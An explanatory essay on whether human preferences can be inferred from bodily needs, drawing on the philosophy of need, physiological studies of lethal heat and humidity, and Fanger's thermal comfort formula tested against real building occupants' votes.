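# Inferring human preferences from biology instead of asking for them

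## What it means to infer a preference from a bodily need

Inferring preferences from biology means working out how people would rank their options from facts about the human body and its surroundings, instead of from what they say or choose. A preference here is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as water above no water, or a bedroom at 19 degrees Celsius above one at 40. Some of these rankings seem so safe to assume that hardly anyone would bother to ask. The method appeals most to people who must act for others who cannot answer, such as a doctor treating an unconscious patient. Designers of AI systems face a similar problem when they want a machine to serve people whose wishes nobody has recorded. However, a person may want something other than what their body needs.

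In *Knowledge of Need*, the philosopher Stephen McLeod (2011) describes Al, who feels very thirsty on a long country walk, sees a pub and says that he needs a drink. On most days he would be right. But if he has been taking a medicine that causes thirst as a side effect, his body may already have all the water it can use. He still feels the same thirst and the same urge to go in and order something. McLeod also mentions a person with a stomach injury who is short of water and longs to drink, but who needs not to drink, because the water has to reach the body some other way.

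### Asking, watching and learning from data

The most direct way to find out what people prefer is to ask them. Their answers, called stated preferences, are limited by how well people understand their options. Someone who lacks a vitamin they have never heard of will not name it in a survey, even if they answer honestly.

Economists have often trusted people's choices over their words. A revealed preference is one inferred from what a person chooses, and its merit is that the person gave something up for it. But a choice shows only how someone ranked the available options as they understood them at the time. *Felt embodiment as a motive in flourishing* distinguishes needs from motives: people need nutrients, but they often eat for taste, and a person with anorexia nervosa may starve to death. Hardship can also distort choices, since people who have had little for years sometimes stop wanting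 more (philosophers call this an adaptive preference).

An algorithm can also estimate preferences from large numbers of statements, ratings or choices. These estimates have the same faults as the data, and are guesses in situations the data do not cover. More data will not fix those faults. For example, if everyone in the sample eats for taste, a larger sample only gives a better estimate of what tastes good to them.

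We often want to know a person's informed preference instead, meaning what they would prefer if they knew the relevant facts. Nobody can observe this directly, because the person usually doesn't know those facts. Facts about the body seem to offer a way to infer it.

### A need is not a strong want

A need here is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, whether or not they want it or know of it. Thomas Pölzler (2021), in *Basic needs in normative contexts*, finds roughly this idea in most of the philosophical literature on basic needs. The harm can be less serious than death, but the person must have little or no way to avoid it without the thing they need.

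Unlike needing, wanting is an attitude towards something. A sailor who needs vitamin C also needs ascorbic acid, because they are the same substance, but a sailor who wants vitamin C may not want ascorbic acid, having never heard the term. Ashley Shaw points out in *Needs as Causes* (2024) that plants have needs too: a lack of water can harm a tree, which has no attitudes. Russ Colton observes in *To Have a Need* (2023) that people have never even thought of much of what they need.

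People use the word "need" more loosely in ordinary speech than theorists do. In the survey behind *Broad, subjective, relative*, participants strongly denied that basic needs must be objective or universal, and they linked basic needs more readily to flourishing than to avoiding serious harm. Some of them may have been thinking of sushi or schnitzel rather than food in general. Philosophers call the particular thing that meets a need in a given place its satisfier. Confusing needs with satisfiers might account for part of the result, but the survey is still a reason not to assume that people who talk about their needs mean what theorists mean.

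Harry Frankfurt tried to work out which needs deserve special weight by sorting them by their relation to desire, in a 1984 paper discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*. A free volitional need depends only on a desire the person could drop, as when a collector needs the last stamp in a series. A constrained volitional need depends on a desire the person cannot shake off, such as an addiction. A non-volitional need does not depend on desire, so a sick person needs medicine whatever they feel about it. Frankfurt thought that going without harms the addict and the patient but not the collector, and that only needs like the addict's and the patient's have moral force.

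Addiction makes it harder to infer preferences from bodily needs. Withdrawal has physical signs, as dehydration does, so a physician who looked only at the signs could report that the patient needs the drug. The physician would be right in a way, but the need exists because of a craving the patient may hate.

David Wiggins assessed needs by how grave the harm would be if they went unmet (badness), how soon someone must act to prevent it (urgency), how far the need resists changes in circumstances or habits (entrenchment), and whether something else would do as well (substitutability). He called a need vital when the harm is grave, the need is entrenched and hardly anything could replace what is missing. Water easily meets this definition. So does vitamin D, whose lack can cause the bone disease rickets, although the harm comes on slowly and urgency is low for a long time. Rice is not a vital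 need because people could eat bread instead.

Biology helps explain why a need is entrenched. Wiggins traced the harm of an unmet need to "laws of nature, unalterable and invariable environmental facts, or facts about human constitution". Pölzler reads that phrase as an account of entrenchment, while the encyclopedia links it to a separate label, "basic". Under either reading, physiologists and ecologists can investigate these needs without asking people what they want.

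### Why nobody feels a need, on McLeod's account

McLeod found that philosophers who write about need commonly hold that people have private access to their needs, but found no argument for this view in their work. The view is tempting because people feel their own hunger and cold, which a physiologist with a table of averages does not feel.

His own argument begins by contrasting need with pain. If Al feels pain, he is in pain, but he can feel thirsty without needing a drink, as the medicine example shows. A person can also need dialysis without feeling any sign of it. Needing also involves necessity, because someone who needs water cannot stay unharmed without it. A sensation can accompany that condition, but it is hard to see how it could contain the information that nothing else would prevent the harm.

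McLeod considers why people might want to believe that patients can feel their needs. If patients could, they would be the best judges of those needs, and nobody could accuse a needs-based policy of overriding their judgement. He answers that this motive for the belief is not evidence for it.

An opponent can still object that someone growing faint for lack of oxygen surely feels something of the need, much as a person can see a heron without knowing that it is a heron. McLeod rejects even this, but his theory of how people know their needs is compatible with it. The theory requires only that nobody knows *that* they need oxygen just by feeling. This weaker claim is much easier to accept, and it is enough for the argument here.

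So people know their needs by inference, or because somebody tells them. McLeod compares needs with medical conditions. A patient reports symptoms and a doctor looks for signs, and both reason from these to what is wrong. Thirst is good evidence of a need to drink unless the person has a defeater, meaning knowledge that cancels the inference, such as Al's knowledge about his medicine. Other feelings are less informative. Recurrent knee pain may show that something is wrong without showing whether the remedy is surgery, exercise or a painkiller.

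The general rules behind such inferences come from experience. People have seen roses wither without water, and the best explanation is that roses *cannot* flourish without it. The observations make that conclusion probable but do not prove it.

If Al infers his needs from signs and general rules, rather than knowing them by some inner sense, then someone with more signs and better rules may do it better, and may know of a need that Al would deny. This is why evidence from outside the person is relevant. The advantage has limits. McLeod accepts that the speaker is normally the better authority in everyday matters, and Shaw doubts that needs can be observed any more than they can be introspected. A physiologist also has to infer a need. She has better premises, but she can still be wrong about a particular person, who may require more omega-3 oils than most people, or a dialysis machine.

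### From bodily fact to preference

Shaw's stock example is Tom, who is dangerously dehydrated and will die unless he drinks soon. To get from Tom's body to Tom's preference, one has to reason as follows:

1. **Bodily fact.** Without water, Tom's body will fail.
2. **Harm.** That would be a serious harm to Tom.
3. **Wish.** Tom wants to avoid this harm, and wants it more than anything he would have to give up for the water.
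4. **Preference.** So Tom ranks drinking above not drinking.

The first two steps together say that Tom has a need. Shaw, building on Wiggins, gives this a precise form. Take all the futures $F$ that are open from now on, with the same past and the same laws of nature. Tom needs $X$ if he has $X$ in every one of those futures in which he stays unharmed:

$$\forall w \in F:\ \text{Unharmed}(w) \rightarrow X(w)$$

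The formula doesn't include Tom's desires. They enter at the third step, and measuring his blood or kidneys won't reveal them. The third step is a claim about Tom's psychology, that he cares about the harm and cares about it more than about whatever competes with it. For most thirsty people, both parts are so obviously true that the step goes unnoticed. It is easier to notice with the hunger striker in *Absolute Biological Needs* (McLeod 2014), who agrees that he needs food and accepts the harm of going without it, but ranks not eating above eating. His protest makes sense only because he knows he needs food.

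The second step also depends on more than biology. McLeod puts claims of need on a spectrum. What an organism needs to stay alive is an empirical matter. What it needs to stay healthy depends partly on a standard of health, and what it needs to flourish depends even more on values. A physiologist can establish that Tom will die, but deciding that a certain amount of tiredness is a serious harm requires a judgement about how people ought to be able to live.

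One problem with Wiggins's formula bears directly on preferences. Colton imagines someone stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. We would say they need a large campfire or warm clothes, and they would certainly accept a dune buggy. But the person could lack any one of these and still come through unharmed, so on Wiggins's account they need none of them, only something like "warmth or a way out". Colton counts this against the formula, which also turns anything true in every future into a need, however irrelevant. As a preliminary repair, Colton proposes that a person needs something if their life would be worse, in a particular way, without it than with it.

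Whichever definition is right, the desert case shows how little we can infer from the body about preferences between actual options. Human physiology gives a ranking of warmth above cold but not of the fire above the buggy, and people mostly choose between satisfiers like these.

Two further complications concern how strict a need is. Colton points out that people need seatbelts and vaccinations, though many would come to no harm without them, so a full account of need has to include probabilities. *Needs of the mind* replaces the strict reading with a graded one, on which the thing needed for an outcome is the thing that suits it best. A heavy screwdriver might do for driving a nail, but a hammer meets the need better. If needs in general work this way, it is harder to say what the minimum is.

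Besides the gap between needing and wanting, there is a gap between a person needing something and others having a reason to provide it. If John has a migraine, his need for a painkiller seems to be both a plain fact and a reason to give him one, so needs seem to connect what is with what ought to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is cautious about this connection. An arsonist needs a match, but that is no reason to give him one. Everyone needs sleep, but only a person who is short of it now gives others a reason to offer a bed. Pölzler raises the deeper worry of how a fact about what someone ought to do could belong with facts like the height of Mount Everest. On McLeod's view, one can accept that people have biological needs and still hold that only beliefs and desires ever justify an action.

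### Barry's objection

The political theorist Brian Barry thought that talk of need hides where the value comes from. In *Political Argument* (1965), a main target of *Two Philosophies of Needs* (McLeod, 2015), he argued that whenever someone says a thing is needed, it makes sense to ask what for. Mary needs a hat to avoid sunburn, and if avoiding sunburn did not matter, neither would the hat. Barry allowed that the ends of human needs usually fall within a narrow range, such as health. He still concluded that a need gets all its importance from its end, so the only interesting questions are about ends. Frankfurt, though interested in needs that do not depend on desire, agreed that every need serves some end.

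Wiggins replied with the example of a man who says he needs £200 to buy a suit. We can agree that the suit costs £200 and still tell him he doesn't need the money, because he doesn't need the suit. If every claim of need were short for "needs it in order to do something", the man could win the argument by saying what he wants the suit for. Wiggins thought this would deliberately misunderstand the objection, since the man has to show that his life will be blighted without the suit. So "need" has a second sense, in which the purpose is always to avoid harm, because that is part of the word's meaning.

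McLeod prefers a different reply, one that does not depend on the meaning of a word. Barry's question "what for?" may always have an answer, but the answer can name an outcome that is nobody's goal. A plant, for example, needs water to survive but has no goals. Requiring an "end" to be something that a mind aims at would mean that plants and newborn babies have no needs of their own, which is hard to believe. But if any natural function can count as an end, a defender of biological needs can agree with Barry that needs serve ends without giving up their own view.

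In *Needing and Necessity*, Guy Fletcher denies that "need" has two senses. He argues that it works like "must", which always refers to some standard supplied by context. "Hillary needs water" could concern her health, a law about carrying water or even her prize plants. But Fletcher thinks it plausible that when a person's welfare is at issue, the standard is the avoidance of harm. In that case, he argues, need is not morally fundamental, because its moral importance comes from the importance of avoiding harm.

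Wiggins and McLeod are right, against Barry, that Tom's need for water does not depend on his plans. But Barry's point about ends still holds, because we can't call the need important, or expect Tom to act on it, without assuming something about harm or about what Tom cares about. Measuring Tom's dehydration more accurately would not change this.

### Three questions, and what a floor is

"People need sleep" can support quite different conclusions, and a study that supports one may be useless for another. With any bodily fact, then, it is worth asking three things separately:

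- **Choice.** Does the fact predict what people choose?
- **Informed choice.** Does it predict what they would choose if they knew the relevant facts?
- **Benefit.** Does it show what is good for them, whatever they choose?

We can learn what people choose by observing their behaviour. To learn what they would choose if they knew the facts, we need evidence of what happens when people learn them or, failing that, an argument about what would happen. To determine what benefits them, we need the judgement about harm in the second step of the inference, which observing more choices will not provide.

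What people need can differ from what they prefer, even when they are well informed. The philosopher James Griffin imagined a group of scholars who must choose between an extension to their library and exercise equipment for their health. The equipment has the better claim to be a need, and the scholars know this, but they prefer the library. Their bodily need predicts neither what they choose nor what they would choose with better information. It may still show that exercise would do them good, but Griffin thought it would be odd to say that anyone was obliged to give them the equipment instead.

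A more modest approach would use biology only to set a floor, a minimum that is met first, and leave most such decisions to learned preferences. For example, a system that allocates a household's money might set aside enough for safe water and food, then spend the rest according to the household's own tastes.

Pölzler distinguishes two ways of putting basic needs first: strong priority, where nothing else counts until everyone's basic needs are met, and weak priority, where those needs count for more than other things but can be outweighed if meeting them would mean giving up enough else. He finds weak priority more plausible in many settings, because under strong priority a single patient with a rare and very expensive condition could use up money that would have helped many others a great deal. A floor with weak priority is easier to defend, but it gives people less assurance that their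 basic needs will be met.

Someone also has to decide where to set the floor, because physiologists can say what happens to a body at each level but not which level is the minimum. Fletcher describes a man, Felipe, whose life is going very well until he falls ill. Without a transplant, he will have long periods of moderate pain and far less enjoyment, but he will not die or lose the ability to run his own life. His claim that he needs the transplant sounds true, yet a floor at bare survival would exclude him. Colton suspects that the ordinary notion of need extends even higher, to the point where a life is going well.

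Guaranteeing someone a minimum also leaves open whether they may refuse it. We can set water aside for Tom without making him drink it.

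## The heat and humidity a human body can survive

Heat is probably the best candidate for a minimum standard that physiologists could set without asking people what they want. A healthy person's core temperature stays near 37°C in every climate, and a rise of about six degrees kills almost everyone. The same physical laws also determine how every body cools, so scientists can calculate conditions that nobody could survive for long.

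### How a body loses heat

A resting adult produces about 100 watts of heat and has to lose it at the same rate. Foster, Meade and Matthews (2025), in *The physiology of survival*, describe the balance with an equation, which in slightly simplified form is:

$$S = H \pm K \pm C \pm R \pm B - E$$

$S$ is the heat the body stores and $H$ is the heat it produces. $K$, $C$ and $R$ are the heat it exchanges with its surroundings by direct contact, moving air and radiation. $B$ is the heat it exchanges through breathing, and $E$ is the heat that evaporating sweat removes. In cool air, the body loses heat by most of these routes. When the air is hotter than the skin, the surroundings heat the body too, and sweat has to remove nearly all of the total.

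Foster and his co-authors give the example of someone doing heavy work in the shade at 40°C, in moderately warm clothing. For each square metre of skin, this person produces 250 watts of heat, gains about 24 from the air and loses 5 through moisture in the breath. Sweat must remove the remaining 269 watts. Each gram that evaporates removes 2,400 joules, so the worker needs to evaporate about 400 grams an hour per square metre of skin, not counting sweat that drips off, which removes no heat.

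Physiologists call heat compensable if the body can lose heat as fast as it gains it. Body temperature then settles slightly above its resting level. In uncompensable heat, $S$ stays positive and body temperature keeps rising.

Sweat evaporates slowly in humid air, so air temperature alone is a poor measure of how well a person can cool down. Wet-bulb temperature, which also accounts for humidity, is the reading of a thermometer with a wet cloth around its bulb and plenty of air blowing over it. In dry air, evaporation cools the cloth well below the air temperature. At 50°C and 25% relative humidity, for example, the wet-bulb temperature is only about 31°C. At 100% relative humidity, nothing evaporates, so the two temperatures are equal.

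Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, used this measure to derive the best-known limit on human survival. By the second law of thermodynamics, an object cannot lose heat through conduction or evaporation to air whose wet-bulb temperature is higher than its own temperature, no matter how wet the object is or how hard the wind blows. Heat flows from the body's core to the skin only if the skin is cooler, and the body normally keeps its skin at 35°C or below. If the skin stays hotter than that, the core heats up, reaching lethal temperatures of 42 to 43°C when the skin is at 37 to 38°C, even in fit people who are used to heat. Prolonged exposure to wet-bulb temperatures above 35°C should therefore be fatal.

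People can store heat for a few hours, so a short peak above a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C isn't necessarily fatal. But very humid heat hardly eases at night, and the body cools inefficiently unless the wet-bulb temperature is a degree or two below skin temperature. Sherwood and Huber weighed these effects and put the limit for a six-hour peak close to 35°C, though they said it could be "a degree or two off".

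Sherwood and Huber calculated the 35°C limit for a person who is naked, soaked with water, out of the sun, in gale-force wind and not working. Anyone who stays above the limit for long without artificial cooling will die. People below it are not necessarily safe, and Sherwood and Huber thought 35°C was probably more than people could tolerate in practice.

### Testing the limit on volunteers

The limit rested on theory for about a decade, until Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues (2021) tested it at Pennsylvania State University in *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*. *Utility of the Heat Index in defining the upper limits*, an analysis from the same project, covers 27 healthy young men and women who each completed two to six trials.

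Each volunteer swallowed a capsule that transmitted their core temperature, put on a T-shirt, shorts and trainers, and pedalled an exercise bicycle gently enough to match everyday activity. After the volunteer had spent half an hour in a climate chamber, the researchers made the air slightly hotter or more humid every five minutes. Core temperature held steady at first and then started to climb, and the researchers recorded the temperature and humidity of the air at that point as the person's limit.

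In the humid trials, with the air at 36 to 40°C, the average limit was a wet-bulb temperature of about 30.6°C. In the hotter, drier trials, the averages were between 25.8 and 27.8°C. Nobody's limit was as high as a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C.

The wet-bulb limits were lower in dry air, even though sweat evaporates more easily there, because the air in those trials was much hotter than the volunteers' skin and heated it directly. The volunteers did not sweat more to make up for it. A low wet-bulb temperature means only that sweat could cool the body if there were enough of it. Vecellio and colleagues concluded that no single wet-bulb threshold can apply to every climate.

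*Why not 35°C?* (Vecellio, Huber and Kenney, 2024), which Huber wrote with two of the Penn State researchers, explains why the measured limits were so far below the one he had helped to derive. The 2010 calculation held the skin at 35°C, whereas the volunteers' skin was at 36 to 38.5°C when they reached their limits. The calculation also assumed fully wet skin, but sweating levels off as the body gets hotter, and clothes slow evaporation. The volunteers lived in central Pennsylvania and were not used to such heat, so people from hotter places might do better.

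Sherwood and Huber estimated when heat makes survival impossible, while the Penn State turning point is where a lightly active person begins to overheat, possibly many hours before any danger of death. The Penn State result therefore doesn't show that healthy young adults die at 31°C. Lu and Romps (2023), in *Is a wet-bulb temperature of 35∘C the correct threshold for human survivability?*, used a more detailed model of a person in the shade. They place 35°C between the most heat in which someone can keep a healthy core temperature and the most they can survive.

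The method was also open to doubt because conditions in the chamber changed every few minutes, and with more time a body might have settled at a new, higher temperature. *Core temperature and heart rate at the upper limit* acknowledges that this can happen in conditions just above a person's measured limit.

*Validating new limits for human thermoregulation* (Meade, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem with 12 volunteers in Ottawa. The researchers first raised the humidity in steps to find each person's turning point, which was a wet-bulb temperature of about 32.3°C. The volunteers then returned for two longer sessions of up to nine hours, in random order, one about 1.4°C above their own turning point and the other about 1.4°C below it.

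In the hotter session, the air was 42°C with 57% humidity and many of the volunteers could not finish, according to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*. The volunteers' core temperatures rose without levelling off. Meade and colleagues projected that core temperatures would reach 40.2°C, a temperature associated with heat stroke, within ten hours.

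This supports the step method, because the volunteers did not settle at a higher temperature even when given hours to do so. However, they also kept overheating in the cooler session, though much more slowly, and the researchers projected that they would take more than 24 hours to reach 40.2°C. The turning point therefore separates fast overheating from slow, and a person in conditions just below it still could not stay there indefinitely.

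### A younger and an older woman in the same room

Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023), in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, modelled how the limit varies between people. They define survivability as keeping core temperature below 43°C for three or six hours. Warming one kilogram of the body by one degree takes about 3 kilojoules, so warming it from 37 to 43°C takes about 18 kilojoules, or roughly 0.8 watts over six hours. A resting person produces 1.8 watts per kilogram, so they have to lose at least 1.0 watts per kilogram to survive the six hours.

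Suppose two healthy women, aged 25 and 70, rest for six hours in a shaded room at 47°C and 25% humidity. The wet-bulb temperature is about 29°C, well under the theoretical limit. The model predicts that the younger woman survives, because her limit at that humidity is an air temperature of 49.9°C, and that the older woman, whose limit is 45.4°C, dies of heat stroke.

The difference comes from sweating, which declines with age. In very humid air her extra sweat cannot evaporate, so the younger woman loses almost all of her advantage. The table gives the highest air temperature each age group can survive for six hours in the shade, according to Vanos and colleagues.

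| Relative humidity | Women aged 18–40 | Women over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53.2°C | 46.4°C |
| 25% | 49.9°C | 45.4°C |
| 50% | 43.3°C | 42.1°C |
| 75% | 38.0°C | 37.4°C |
| 100% | 34.3°C | 34.0°C |

These figures are for healthy people and count only deaths from heat stroke. The model leaves out illness and acclimatisation, the body's gradual adjustment to heat.

The same researchers also modelled liveability, the most activity a person can keep up without storing heat. They measure it in METs, where one MET is the energy a person uses at complete rest. In the shade at 25°C, a young adult can sustain about 5 METs in humid air, enough for dancing, and 8.4 in dry air, enough for running. Direct sun lowers these limits by about one MET. In hot, dry air, older adults can manage 2.5 to 3 METs less than younger ones, which can be the difference between walking and sitting still. Some conditions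 are survivable but not liveable, meaning that a person would live through them but would overheat doing anything more strenuous than sitting.

A separate model from the US Army's environmental medicine institute produces similar results. Xu, Rioux and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, counted conditions as liveable if core temperature stayed below about 38°C for six hours. For someone barely active, the limits ranged from 34°C at 95% humidity to 50°C at 5%.

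Exercise can be dangerous in much milder heat. *A case report on the physiological responses to extreme heat* describes a healthy 37-year-old man who walked and ran lightly outdoors for about 40 minutes during Sicily's July 2023 heatwave. Conditions were below the laboratory limits, but his core temperature reached 39.1°C and his heart rate reached 209 beats a minute.

Acclimatisation helps people tolerate heat. Larry Kenney, who works on the Penn State project, told the Penn State Institute of Energy and the Environment that heat deaths in American football are most common in the first days of preseason practice, and that the risk drops significantly after a few sessions. With longer exposure to heat, people sweat more effectively and have lower core temperatures. This could raise the limits measured in the laboratory, but it can't raise Sherwood and Huber's limit, which already assumes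 perfect evaporation.

### Heatwaves that kill below the limit

*Reclassifying lethal heat* (Rouse, Debnath and colleagues, 2026) compared such limits with records of 125,411 heatwaves in 140 cities between 1980 and 2014. Published studies had reported deaths in 979 of these heatwaves. None of the 979 passed a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, and more than half (554) stayed below 25°C.

The first of these findings is weak evidence for or against the limit, because such weather hardly ever occurs. Sherwood and Huber found no wet-bulb temperature above 31°C in their records, and *Who Pays the Heat Debt?* mentions only short episodes near or above 35°C, in parts of South Asia and the Persian Gulf. The deaths below 25°C are a bigger problem for using wet-bulb temperature as a guide.

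An alarm that sounded whenever the wet-bulb temperature passed 25°C would have caught 425 of the 979 lethal heatwaves in this dataset and missed the 554 below that level. It would also have sounded in 15,968 heatwaves with no reported deaths, or about 38 false alarms for each correct one. Raising the threshold to 30°C would still have left 1,343 false alarms, more than the total number of lethal heatwaves.

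Rouse and colleagues then trained a program to predict which heatwaves would be lethal. Using only temperature and humidity, it identified 31% of the lethal ones in the test data, and about 3% of its alarms were correct. They added information such as the population's age, average body mass index and level of development, and how much hotter the heatwave was than the preceding months. The program then identified 66% of the lethal heatwaves, and 69% of its alarms were correct. It did almost as well when they removed the heatwave's own temperature and humidity.

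They propose calling a heatwave "threshold" if the body cannot lose heat fast enough, and "shock" if the temperature rises too far above what people are used to. They say lethal heatwaves below 25°C are almost certainly shock heatwaves.

About 69% of the heatwaves in the data were in Europe, and none were in Africa or South America, so many of the places where humid heat is worst are missing. A heatwave also counts as lethal only if somebody reported the deaths. Since the health and development figures are national, the program may partly be predicting which countries count their heat deaths. That would make its predictions look better than they are, but it would not explain the deaths that researchers did record at low wet-bulb temperatures. Paris alone had 4,867 excess deaths in the European heatwave of 2003, and according to *The existential risk space of climate change*, deaths in that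 heatwave occurred at wet-bulb temperatures below 28°C.

Even a correct physical limit can predict deaths badly, because most people who die in hot weather do not die of heat stroke. Foster and colleagues argue that most heat deaths probably happen while the body is still controlling its temperature, and are caused by the strain of doing so. Blood vessels in the skin widen to release heat, so the heart has to pump more blood to maintain blood pressure. A heart that is failing or slowed by beta-blockers may not manage this. The body also diverts blood from the kidneys and gut, which can damage them.

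These deaths depend on the health of a person's heart and kidneys and on the medicines they take, none of which appear in Sherwood and Huber's calculation. Their limit can also make a place look more dangerous than it is. *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* points out that people live in harsh climates by protecting themselves from the extremes.

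### Where protection should begin

Several hours at a wet-bulb temperature above 35°C without cooling would kill people, which is a serious harm by almost any account of need. A minimum standard that kept everyone out of such conditions would be easy to justify, though at present it would protect very few people.

The limit also predicts fairly well what people choose, at least if they are free to leave. Filingeri and Koch Esteves describe behaviour, such as moving somewhere cooler, as the first line of defence against heat (*How hot is too hot for people?*, 2025). Robert Meade, who volunteered in his own study, recalled that in the chamber "your brain is just screaming at you that you should leave" (*Why Heat Waves Make You Miserable*, Harvard Magazine, 2025).

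In milder heat, people may have good reasons to stay. Meade has also worked with a team studying poor women who work in very hot conditions in Gujarat, India. The researchers call the range below the point where the body can no longer control its temperature "the zone of misery", because heat there disturbs sleep and mood and can reduce what people earn. A woman who keeps working in it may prefer a day's pay to a day in the shade, but this doesn't show that she would turn down shade if she could have it and still be paid. She would almost certainly stop if she learned that the next six hours would kill her, but she might carry on if she learned that they would slightly raise her risk of a heart attack, and physiology could not show that she was wrong to do so.

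The evidence supports several wet-bulb temperatures as the threshold for a floor. Sherwood and Huber's limit is 35°C, healthy young adults start to overheat at about 31°C in humid air, and a healthy older woman at rest can die at 28°C if the air is dry. People with heart disease can be at risk in much milder weather, and people become uncomfortable at even lower temperatures. Choosing one threshold means deciding how much risk is acceptable and for whom.

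Official thresholds can make this choice look more scientific than it is. The US National Weather Service has danger categories for its heat index, another measure that combines temperature and humidity. *Coping with extreme heat* traces these categories to a chart in a 1981 review, which did not explain where its figures came from.

Even when the threshold is clear, someone still has to decide how to keep people cool. An electric fan is a cheap option, but when the air is hotter than the skin, it blows extra heat onto the body. It may still help a little by speeding up the evaporation of sweat, though Foster and colleagues think the benefit is usually too small to rely on above about 35°C. They recommend air conditioning or moving somewhere cooler, which many people cannot afford.

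Setting different thresholds for different people is one way to avoid the problem of a single threshold. Rouse and colleagues suggest that Britain's heat alerts, which depend on absolute temperature, could instead account for the season and target vulnerable groups. To set a threshold for one person, we would need to know their age, their illnesses and medicines, what weather they are used to and whether they can get somewhere cool. The easiest way to find out most of this is to ask them.

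## Predicting from heat balance what room temperature people want

Indoors, people usually care about comfort rather than survival. Engineers have to plan for a temperature when they design an office, but they can rarely ask the people who will work there. Many of them use a formula that the Danish engineer Ole Fanger published in 1970, which predicts from the body's heat balance how people will rate a room's temperature. The formula is a good test of whether physiology can replace asking, because researchers can compare its predictions with what people in finished buildings say.

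### Fanger's formula

The formula gives the predicted mean vote (PMV), the average rating a large group of people would give a room on a seven-point scale. The scale runs from −3 (cold) through −2 (cool), −1 (slightly cool), 0 (neutral), +1 (slightly warm) and +2 (warm) to +3 (hot). Four of the six inputs describe the room: air temperature, the average temperature of the surrounding surfaces, air speed and humidity. The other two are the heat people's activity produces and the insulation their clothing provides.

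Fanger started from a person whose skin temperature and sweating are at the levels that go with comfort, and worked out how much heat this person would lose to the room. The difference between the heat they produce and the heat they would lose is the thermal load, $L$. If $L$ is zero, they can stay in balance and comfortable at the same time. If it is negative, the room draws off more heat than they produce, and they will feel cool. *Predicted Mean Vote Index (PMV)* gives the formula as:

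$$\text{PMV} = (0.303\,e^{-0.036M} + 0.028)\,L$$

$M$ is the heat a person produces, and both $M$ and $L$ are in watts per square metre of body surface. The part in brackets converts watts into votes, and no law of physics determines how many watts it takes before someone calls a room "slightly cool". The model came from climate-chamber experiments with 1,396 people, mainly students (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019, *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*). Researchers also have to ask people whether they are comfortable to learn which skin temperature goes with comfort. The formula therefore still depends on asking, and it applies one group's answers to everyone else.

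A second formula estimates the percentage of people who will be dissatisfied (PPD), counting everyone who would vote −2 or lower, or +2 or higher:

$$\text{PPD} = 100 - 95\,e^{-(0.03353\,\text{PMV}^4 + 0.2179\,\text{PMV}^2)}$$

Even when the predicted vote is exactly neutral, this comes to 5%.

Take an office where the air and walls are at 22°C, the humidity is 60% and the air is almost still, moving at 0.1 metres a second. The staff work at desks in light summer clothes and produce about 70 watts per square metre. If their skin stayed at a comfortable temperature, they would lose heat as follows:

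| Route | Heat lost (W/m²) |
|---|---|
| Radiation to walls and furniture | 32 |
| Moving air | 30 |
| Evaporation from the skin | 16 |
| Breathing | 6 |
| **Total** | **84** |

The thermal load is 70 − 84 = −14 watts per square metre. At this level of activity, each watt per square metre shifts the predicted mean vote by about 0.053, so the vote is about −0.75, close to "slightly cool", and 17% of the staff should be dissatisfied. With everything else unchanged, the predicted vote reaches neutral at about 24.5°C. If the staff wore typical winter indoor clothing instead, the predicted vote would be about +0.2 at 22°C, and nobody would need to turn up the heating.

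### Comparing the predictions with real votes

Cheung and colleagues tested the formula on a global database of 107,583 records, collected by researchers who measured conditions in real buildings and asked occupants how warm they felt at that moment. Of these records, 56,771 included both an occupant's answer and enough measurements to calculate a prediction.

The prediction matched the vote 34% of the time. It explained 8% of the variation in the votes and was wrong by about one unit on average, the difference between "neutral" and "slightly warm". It was least accurate in rooms where it predicted that people would feel cold. Only 7% of the people there said they felt cold, whereas a random guess among the seven options would be right 14% of the time.

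Fanger meant to predict the average vote of a group, not each person's vote, but the averages did not match either. When the predicted vote went up by one unit, the average actual vote went up by only 0.41. People felt close to neutral in a much wider range of conditions than the formula implies. They rated conditions acceptable in about three quarters of votes from rooms that should have felt cool or cold, and unacceptable in about a quarter of votes from rooms that should have felt neutral.

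Cheung and colleagues also built two models that used only air temperature. They set the first model's boundaries between "cool", "neutral" and so on by engineering judgement, and it was right 35% of the time. For the second, a machine-learning algorithm chose the boundaries that gave the highest accuracy. That model was right 43% of the time, and its "neutral" category covered everything from 18 to 30°C.

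The second model's success is less impressive than it looks, because guessing "neutral" every time would also have beaten Fanger's formula. Of the 56,771 votes, 23,035 were "neutral", so that guess would have been right 41% of the time. Air temperature alone is therefore not a good predictor of how an individual feels, and adding five more inputs did not help.

Some of the error may come from the inputs rather than the formula. It is hard to measure how much heat an office worker produces. *Comfort is in the mind of the beholder* (De Dear, Foldvary and colleagues, 2016) describes a desktop monitor that measures the four properties of the room but assumes a standard level of activity and estimates clothing from the outdoor temperature at 6 a.m. that day. Cheung and colleagues could not tell how much of the inaccuracy came from estimates like these, but they point out that if trained researchers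 cannot measure the inputs well enough, building managers are unlikely to do better.

The second formula did better when the researchers gave it people's actual votes on how warm they felt instead of predicted ones. For people who voted neutral, slightly cool or slightly warm, its prediction was within eight percentage points of the share who found the conditions unacceptable.

Even an accurate prediction of how warm people feel would not be enough to tell what temperature they want, because people do not always prefer a room that feels neutral. In tropical, arid and continental climates, people who felt slightly cool were the least likely to find their conditions unacceptable.

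### Why people accept different temperatures in different buildings

People open windows, take off jackets and get used to their surroundings, but engineers who apply Fanger's formula treat them as passive. In *Developing an adaptive model of thermal comfort and preference* (1998), de Dear and Brager argued that such adjustments change which temperatures people find comfortable. They collected about 21,000 observations from 160 buildings on four continents to test this idea, known as adaptive comfort.

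De Dear and Brager distinguished three kinds of adaptation. People change their behaviour, for example by dressing differently or taking a siesta. Their bodies acclimatise, though this seems to matter little at ordinary indoor temperatures. Their expectations also change, so that the same sensation bothers them less. They found that people in naturally ventilated buildings tolerated a much wider range of temperatures than people in air-conditioned ones, and that changes in behaviour could explain only part of the difference.

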